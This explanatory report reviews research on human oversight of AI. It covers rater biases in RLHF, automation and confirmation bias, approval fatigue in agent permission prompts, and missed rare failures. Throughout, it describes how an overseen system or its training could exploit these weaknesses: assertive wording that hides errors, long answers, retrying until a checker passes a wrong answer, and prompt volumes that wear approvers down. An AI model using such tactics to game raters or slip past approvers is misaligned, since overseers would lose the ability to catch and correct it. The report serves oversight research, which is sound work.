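# Finding the exploitable weaknesses of the people who oversee AI

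## What makes a human error exploitable

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. AI companies rely on oversight to train their models and to monitor those already in use, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight depends on human judgement, which fails in ways that psychologists have studied for decades. Some of these failures matter far more than others when the system under review is rewarded, or allowed to act, whenever a person approves.

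### The overseers and their work

An overseer is any person whose judgement should catch or correct bad AI behaviour. Some overseers are raters, who score or compare outputs. In a comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Others are approvers, who allow or refuse an action before it happens. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on several of the company's plans.

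A reviewer looks at finished work. For example, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro leave agents running overnight and find completed code changes in the morning. A judge decides a question after hearing arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people recruited online read either a debate between two AI systems or a single AI consultant's case, then decided whether a claim about COVID-19 was true.

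Raters' judgements have the widest effect because companies train models on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to questions. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. A wider gap between two scores means that a rater is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score better, with a penalty for changing it too much. The language model therefore trains on a statistical summary of what raters approved, which includes any consistent pattern in their approval, sound or unsound. AI models now do some of the rating too, at less than a cent per judgement compared with a dollar or more for a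 person, though Lambert finds that they have not fully replaced people.

### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of bad items the overseer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items the overseer rejects. Both are needed, because anyone can lower one by letting the other rise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, gives the example of an overseer who rejects 99% of errors, a miss rate of 1%, but also rejects 58% of good items. Such an overseer may be suspicious of everything, so the researchers also recorded whether each correct rejection named the actual fault.

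A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often an approver misses dangerous commands. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, an approver who clicks yes every time is right 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. Real approvers can come close to this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, a miss rate of about 86%. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual.

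The names are not standard. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm" to mean accepting wrong AI advice, which is a miss under the definition above.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Suppose raters misclick one time in ten. If 80% prefer answer A, its recorded share falls to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A still wins, and does so reliably with enough votes, because random errors of this kind favour neither answer.

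Systematic error recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so collecting more labels does not reduce it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with a small model. If a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain style of answer, the overall preference for that style rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, whether there are a thousand labels or a million.

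The shift can also be hard to detect, because raters who share an employer, a region and a schedule may make the same errors. In the model, with groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. That raises the standard error from about 1.6 points, at which a 3-point shift would be just detectable, to about 7 points, at which it would not.

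Training can then enlarge the bias. If raters prefer an answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, the gap between its reward score and the alternative's grows by about 0.12. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration and have not measured any effect of strain in real RLHF data. The same calculation applies to any bias of that size, whatever its cause.

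Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise but low bias, meaning little systematic error, while AI feedback has the reverse. Yet the same book lists several biases found in preference data, including too much weight on the opening of an answer and a preference for answers that are long or agree with the user's stated beliefs.

A human failure mode is exploitable if it is a systematic error and the overseen system, or the process that trains it, can bring about the conditions that trigger it. The clearest example is length. Longer answers look more helpful to raters, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the model controls the length of its answers. Because longer answers score higher and training makes high-scoring answers more common, answers grow longer even if the model doesn't know about the bias or intend to exploit it. Models trained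 for approval can learn misleading habits in the same way.

Security testers similarly treat a weakness on a scanner's list as a serious finding only when they can show that someone could use it under realistic assumptions (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*).

### Hard cases

The definition turns on who or what controls the trigger, and this is not always obvious.

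A tired rater's attention lapses at unpredictable moments. These lapses are random errors, so a model cannot time its outputs to exploit them. But the frequency of lapses may be quite predictable, and in some jobs the system affects it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention. In the company's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The agent's own requests produce those prompts, so an approver's fatigue is exploitable in a way that a rater's is not, as long as a manager rather than the model sets the rater's workload. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported that how closely they watch an agent depends on time, fatigue, how risky the task feels and how far they trust the agent.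 An agent's conduct can plausibly affect perceived risk and trust as well.

A rater's tiredness would become exploitable if it biased their judgement towards something a model can write. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan to test it.

Some biases can't be triggered by anything a model writes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons, raters favored whichever answer came second, by a difference of 5.1%. The researchers suggest that the later answer may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. If the first explanation is right, the error is systematic, but a model can't exploit it through wording because wording doesn't determine the order. Shuffling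 the answers turns the bias into noise. A careless training process could still reward a model for its position, for instance by always showing the newest model's answer second. Shuffling doesn't help when raters judge an answer by its opening lines, because the model writes those lines.

Lack of expertise becomes exploitable when the overseer relies on a cue that the system controls, or habitually accepts whatever is too hard to follow. If a rater who cannot read code simply guesses at random, the labels are useless and the check protects nobody, but training has no pattern to pick up. Few people guess at random, though. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that people without any expertise can judge the trustworthiness of an expert's message from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. These features may be a fair guide among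 human experts, but a language model can easily vary them independently of whether its answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data. Teaching the rater to read code would remove the cause of this weakness, but it would not obviously change a preference for long answers, which needs a different remedy.

### Why a low average error rate is not enough

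Suppose a rater approves only 5% of wrong answers. If a system submits 50 wrong answers, each with an independent 5% chance of approval, the probability that the rater approves at least one is 1 - 0.95^50, or about 92%. The probability first exceeds 50% at 14 answers.

Random error is enough to produce this result when the system needs to pass only once, because a single slip then helps it as much as a blind spot would. In a large set of training labels, one slip has little effect among thousands of other labels.

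How much repeated tries help depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the 5% comes from a few subjects that the rater knows nothing about, so that the rater either misses all 50 wrong answers to a question or catches all of them. Then 50 tries at one question are no better than one, and the probability of success stays at 5%. If the tries are independent but a second rater must also agree, each wrong answer has a 0.25% chance of being accepted, and 50 tries succeed about 12% of the time, provided that the two raters' misses are unrelated. If the raters tend to miss the same errors, the second adds little. With one rater, if the first wrong answer caught ends the whole run, the system has to succeed on its first attempt, and the probability is again 5%.

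The other assumption is that the system gets feedback on whether its answers are approved. When a single approval does the harm, as when an approver lets a destructive command run, the 92% stands even without that feedback. Feedback affects what the system does next. If there are 20 equally common kinds of wrong answer, and the rater always catches 19 and always passes one, the miss rate is 5%. A system that tries the kinds at random will find the one that passes after 20 attempts on average, and if it then produces only that kind, the miss rate rises to 100%. The rater is no worse than before, but the 5% applied only to the old mix of answers. Without feedback, the system would keep spreading its wrong answers over all 20 kinds, and the miss rate would stay at 5%. RLHF supplies this feedback because every answer the model produces in training gets a score.

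Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of repeated tries when software tests, rather than people, checked the work. They had language models write many solutions to programming exercises, then ran a fuller set of hidden tests on the solutions that passed the standard tests. Extra tries could not lower the probability that a passing solution was wrong, and weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often.

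Exercises that take many tries are mostly hard ones, where correct solutions are scarce. If a model is right once in a hundred attempts, and the checker passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones, then about five out of six accepted solutions are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. They also warn that models trained on such feedback may learn the checker's weaknesses instead of the task. These figures will not carry over to human overseers, because people tire and grow suspicious and test suites do not. But retrying until an answer is accepted selects for the mistakes of any checker that sometimes passes a wrong answer.

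UK AISI asks a similar question about trained models: given a limit on how often they err, how can we ensure that their errors aren't structured in a way that works against human intent? Some oversight protocols are designed on the assumption that a share of human judgements will be wrong and that no one knows which ones. The pattern of errors matters for these protocols too, as well as the number.

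### What an effective overseer needs

Exploitation has to damage something that the overseer needs, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list what that is. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derive four requirements:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button does not count.
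- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose that action and carry it through. A person badly short of sleep may fail here, and so may one whose job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Competence is not a fifth item, because in their view it works by making the others easier to meet.

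Psychological weaknesses mostly don't reduce an overseer's causal power. Exhaustion reduces epistemic access and self-control. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking, first deprives the overseer of knowledge of the situation. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, it can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues interpret as a failure of either self-control or intentions. An approver who has clicked through two hundred harmless prompts may have full power to refuse the next one but no longer be reading it, and an inspection of the buttons and permissions would not reveal the problem.

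On the same account, a person who lacks knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, so an organisation can have a nominal overseer who is neither effective nor answerable. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) urges organisations to treat human oversight as a system that itself needs securing.

### The problem of systematic human error

Psychologists have long documented distortions in human judgement. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) argues that these distortions contaminate the feedback used to train production AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied the psychological literature to the evaluation of open-ended text.

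UK AISI poses this as a research problem called "systematic human error". A model produces text, code or actions whose quality people could in principle establish, even if it isn't immediately apparent. Human raters express preferences about these outputs, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and developers train the model on those preferences. The model has more knowledge of the task than the raters or their AI assistants. The problem is how developers can still end up with a model whose outputs are good.

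The assumption that quality is knowable rules out differences of preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the case of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Neither user is mistaken, so there is no error to exploit. The assumption that the model knows more than its raters already often holds in programming, where, as UK AISI notes, a judge may be unable to tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

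The institute treats the whole problem as one of mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good collective results from imperfect participants. Its open questions include whether to give more weight to confident raters, whether discussion before rating helps, and whether giving raters more time helps more than collecting more ratings. It also asks whether raters with AI help tend to ignore it or follow it uncritically.

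## Cognitive bias in people who check AI answers

Automation bias leads people to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and to discount evidence that the machine is wrong. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for, notice and remember whatever supports an existing belief, wherever that belief came from. Either can lead an overseer to approve a wrong answer, and researchers have begun to test for both in oversight tasks.

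### Telling the two apart

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked people to check AI answers to difficult questions. In one question, which appears in the paper's extended version (2025), the task is to pick the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, a constructed language. The only difference is that one translation uses *klaku* and the other uses *krixa*. The AI system recommends *klaku*, on the grounds that it means "cry" while *krixa* means "scream".

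Suppose the recommendation is wrong. A rater who accepts it without looking anything up, because the system is usually right, shows automation bias. A rater who opens a dictionary already leaning towards *klaku*, finds "cry" and stops there, without looking up the other word or checking the grammar, shows confirmation bias. This would happen in the same way if the leaning had come from a friend or the rater's own guess. The two biases often occur together, because a rater who trusts the machine adopts its answer and then strengthens that belief by checking selectively. An experimenter can separate them by telling raters that the same answer came from a person. If they accept it just as readily, their trust in machines is not the cause.

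Automation bias can also occur when the system gives no advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the system raised no alarm. An approver who allows a dangerous command because no warning came with it makes an error of omission. In the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice even when they have reason to think it is better than their own judgement.

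### From a known bias to a test

The method is to take a bias that psychologists have documented and predict what mistake it would cause in an oversight task. The researcher then gives people tasks with known correct answers, varies whatever should trigger the bias, and counts the mistakes. If confirmation bias affects fact-checking, for example, people who have seen a wrong AI answer should become more confident in it as they research. If confident wording misleads raters, they should miss more factual errors in assertive text than in cautious text.

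Researchers need the correct answers to judge whether people were right to change their minds to agree with an AI, because doing so is often right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their initial judgement of whether the figure was above or below 25% to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and overturned 38 correct judgements.

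The 38 bad changes are about 7% of the 560 assessments, the rate of automation bias the study reports. But the advice was right in some of those assessments, so wrong advice must have led to bad changes more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not change how often these errors occurred, but it made them larger.

### Checking answers by research

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants adjusted the slider, researched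 the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability.

A randomly chosen half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer. For the funeral sentence, the first question was what exactly *klaku* means.

The guidance did not measurably improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points, so a small benefit remains possible. Specialists who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

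On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online than before, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as proof that the AI was correct. In the extended version, the researchers report that the last 39 participants, who were also offered $15 for every correct answer, became more confident in wrong answers too.

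Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If someone weighs evidence correctly, the log odds they give to a wrong answer should on average fall or stay the same as evidence comes in. Any one search may mislead, but an average rise over many people and questions points to a systematic error rather than bad luck with the evidence. The main doubt is that there were only 12 wrong answers. GPT-4 learned from text much like what participants found online, so the questions it got wrong may be ones on which the web itself is misleading.

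The study also can't show how much of the rise came from seeing the AI's answer first, because everyone in the two main groups saw it. Ten other people answered the same questions using only web search and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 other participants. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, but scores varied much less among those who had seen GPT-4's answers (a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, compared with 12), as one would expect if most of them usually gave the same answers as GPT-4.

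### What simple deference would have scored

Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it would have scored 75%. Participants did no better after about 16 hours of research each, or roughly 1,700 hours in total.

Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, a checker could exceed 75% accuracy only by rejecting wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. A checker who rejects 26% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones is 74% accurate, and so is one who rejects 11% and 5%, although the first catches more than twice as many errors.

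If a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, either of these checkers is better than one who accepts every answer, even if they score slightly below the model. But a protocol meant to improve accuracy should at least do better than deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing new protocols against open consultancy, in which a person hears one AI system argue for the answer it has chosen. They knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model.

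### An earlier success reconsidered

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. To study how people might supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves, they chose tasks on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Participants could question the model however they liked before answering.

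On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, unaided people scored 57%. The model also scored 57% when asked directly, and 66% with the best prompting method. People working with the model scored 75%. In the other task, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story too long to read in that time. Unaided people scored 49%, the model scored 67% at its best, and people working with the model scored 77%.

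The experiment was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person had outscored the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers of a more capable system would not. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that participants sometimes accepted confident false claims they could not check. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

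Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU questions they got right, compared with 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman and colleagues ran with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the participants' advantage may have come from the simple strategy of answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. The reading task showed no such pattern, which makes sense because nobody could know the story in advance.

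The scores fit this explanation. Suppose people know some of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. A score of 57% then means they know about 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57% of those, the team's score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what Bowman and colleagues observed.

This is not proof, because the calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on those they can. If the same questions are hard for both people and the model, deference alone would give less than 75%, and the participants' questioning must have helped. The message counts are also ambiguous, because a hard question tends to produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer, whatever strategy people use.

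If the explanation is at least partly right, though, the gain will not last. In the example, people catch the model's mistakes on the 43% of questions where they know the answer. As the model learns what people know, its remaining mistakes end up in the other 57%, where people accept its answers. The team's accuracy keeps rising because the model's does, but the share of the model's mistakes that people catch falls to zero. Training on such judgements would reward wrong answers as well as correct ones, except on subjects people know.

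Recchia and colleagues had also run a preliminary experiment in which participants could get little help from their own knowledge. They gave 192 people four questions each from the same fields and let them talk to GPT-3.5, an older model that had answered 75% of the questions correctly on its own. People who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model itself. Others could also read a kind of one-turn debate, in which the model had written arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, which was neither significantly different from the model's score nor clearly better than the first group's.

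One of UK AISI's open questions is whether people can judge a stronger model's answers better when they can question it. Here, people who questioned the model did worse than they would have by accepting its first answer.

When the model's original answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than those who had not, a hopeful result that the averages obscure. Recchia and colleagues also examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. People would have fewer such chances to find the right answer if the model's mistakes were consistent. These experiments provide little evidence about debates of several turns,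 which are a stronger protocol.

### Confident wording

The people in these experiments knew that the AI system was usually right. Raters can also be misled by the way an answer is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark the answers that contained factual errors. Because style might also affect the number of real errors, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

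| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. The cautious answers probably contained fewer real errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

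The sample has about 60 answers per style, so the percentages are rough, and the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sample size to explain. Hosking and colleagues had also expected complicated language to make text seem more trustworthy, but crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

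This weakness is exploitable if training rewards confidence, and there are signs that it does. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this may be because good answers tend to sound more confident. Factual errors also lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

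### Length and formatting

Recent studies have measured how strongly raters favour long answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly linked to the ratings as text measures of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity.

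In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted between two models' answers, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Some of this may reflect quality, since the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers. When the researchers considered several features together, lists and bold text mattered more than length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, found that bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length had only a modest effect, so the strength of the preference for longer answers depends on the data.

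These figures don't prove that raters are making a mistake, because a longer answer may be better. To find out, researchers have to change the length and see whether raters' choices change. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that an AI model had written under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers chose the better document 67% of the time. But the better documents were usually longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the weaker ones to make them the longer ones, and repeated 300 of the comparisons.

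Length accounts for an estimated 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that applies to the whole study, the lawyers would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time if length hadn't helped them. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough document has to cover unusual cases.

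Asking raters what they value is not enough to uncover a preference for longer answers. Raters in Chen and colleagues' data said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, but these statements did not predict how much they rewarded length. Those who had specifically asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

### Whether experts do better

Most of these participants were lay people, while AI companies can hire specialists. The lawyers' apparent reliance on length and the medical experts' changes of mind show that expertise doesn't fully protect against bias, though it may help. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target identification task, offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm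 than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The difference may come from the cadets' training in military technology and AI, or from whatever led them to attend West Point.

Kahn and colleagues point out that algorithm aversion, or distrust of automated systems, can do as much harm as excessive trust. Their example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In an experiment it cites, 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

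Researchers who use lay participants argue that scalable oversight is meant for situations in which the system knows more than any available expert, and that a lay person checking surgical advice is a fair model of an expert in that position. The comparison is imperfect, because experts usually have a better idea of where to look and of what they don't know. Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker with expert judges. Specialists are therefore worth hiring for tasks their knowledge covers, but good results on those tasks would not show that they could supervise a system that knew more than they did.

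### Replication and undiscovered biases

Some classic findings about bias have not held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The best-known failures concern social priming, the idea that brief exposure to certain words or images changes people's later behaviour without their noticing. A list of biases from a psychology textbook is therefore an unreliable guide to how overseers will behave.

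The method takes only its hypotheses from psychology and tests them afresh on the oversight task, so a bias that doesn't exist should produce no effect, as happened with complicated language. This safeguard works as long as researchers make their predictions in advance. Otherwise, they can explain almost any result after the fact, because psychology includes both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion. Recchia and colleagues registered their main hypotheses about accuracy beforehand, but their findings that confidence in wrong answers rose and that seeing both arguments helped came from exploratory analyses.

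The new findings also need replication, and results so far are mixed. Confidence rose in both waves of participants in the main experiment. The research guidance seemed to reduce accuracy from 74% to 72% in the first wave, but not in the second, after the researchers changed the payments and instructions. The preference for longer answers appears in many datasets, though its size varies.

More fundamentally, the method can find only the biases that someone thinks to test. Training is not limited in this way, because it rewards whatever raters approve, even if psychologists haven't identified the reason. Researchers can widen the search by measuring many features at once, as Chen and colleagues did with twelve, or by reading overseers' own accounts of their decisions. Someone must still choose the features or recognise the pattern. An automated search for inputs that cause errors needs no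 theory of why people make them, but it may leave the cause unexplained. Testing a hypothesis starts with a proposed cause, which makes it easier to think of a remedy.

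## Missed failures when failures are rare

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, a quarter of the AI system's answers were wrong, but most overseers see failures far less often. UK AISI expects that people who audit AI agents may see a stream of actions that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and give two main reasons why people miss rare events. Attention can decline over a long watch, and people who seldom see a target become less willing to report one.

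### Attention over time

Vigilance decline is the tendency of people to detect fewer events as a long period of monitoring goes on. In an early experiment, people watched a clock-like dial for occasional jumps of its hand and began to miss more of them after 10 to 15 minutes. One theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, which would explain why the decline is steeper when events come faster. Another is that monotony makes people's minds wander.

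Findings like this are probably why a European rule limits airport security officers to 20 minutes of X-ray screening at a time. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 officers at an international airport screen for up to an hour at a time over four months, and measured how many fake threats the officers detected. Detection held steady when the workload was low or average, but declined when it was high, as officers sped up. In an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues summarise, officers who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of fake threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

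The officers in the four-month study could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so those who continued for an hour may have been unusually alert. However, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) also found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, even among officers who had no breaks.

Time on task therefore seems to affect performance less when people inspect images than when they watch a dial. When performance does decline over time, people watching for simple signals respond more slowly, whereas people inspecting images often respond faster and raise fewer false alarms, as if to save effort. An approver who clicks through prompts faster and faster would fit the image-inspection pattern.

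### The prevalence effect

In most vigilance experiments the signal is brief, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until the user responds. When people can look for as long as they like, one might expect them to find nearly every target, however rare.

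People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, is low. This is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search, in which people missed 7% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 30% at a prevalence of 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

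Overseers miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, but fewer get through in total. Out of 1,000 items, a 7% miss rate lets through 35 bad ones if half the items are bad, and a 30% miss rate lets through three if 1% are bad. The higher miss rate matters when each missed failure could do serious damage. It also means that a test in which half the items are bad will make an overseer look much more reliable than they are in ordinary work.

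One kind of failure can be rare even if failures in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They may have missed the rarest items partly because they were unsure what those items looked like. Either way, a reviewer with a good record on common bugs could still be poor at catching a kind of failure they have almost never seen.

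### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two measures: how well people can tell bad items from good ones, and how readily they reject items. It assumes that the overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is and rejects any item above a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how much more suspicious bad items seem than good ones on average, measured in standard deviations.

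Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 code changes, of which 10 are bad. The reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for good changes and 2 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. Sensitivity is therefore 2, wherever the reviewer sets the criterion.

| Criterion | Miss rate | Bad changes accepted, out of 10 | False alarm rate | Good changes rejected, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.6 | 16% | 157 |
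| 2 | 50% | 5 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 3.3 | 90% | 9 | 0.05% | 0.5 |

If the criterion moves from 1 to 2, the miss rate triples, even though the reviewer can tell good changes from bad as well as before. But the total number of errors falls from about 159 to 28, because good changes far outnumber bad ones and the reviewer wrongly rejects fewer of them. A reviewer trying to minimize total errors would set the criterion at about 3.3 and miss nine of the ten bad changes.

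That would be reasonable if a miss did no more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as harmful, the least harmful criterion is 1 + ½ ln(99/k), where 99 is the number of good changes for each bad one. This equals 1 when k is 99. People may adjust to how rare the failures are without allowing for how much harm each one does.

Experiments mostly support this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

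The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is also open to question because it assumes that bad items vary as much as good ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites evidence that a measure without this assumption works better for baggage screening.

### Rare failures in real work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists show the effect in their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the caseload of 14 specialists at a hospital. They gave the images fictitious names and added them slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

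Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory. Half the cases were cancers, and the radiologists missed 12% of them. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

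False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% at work, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms should have fallen to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. The published rates imply that sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly at work, although 50 cases of each kind are too few for a precise estimate.

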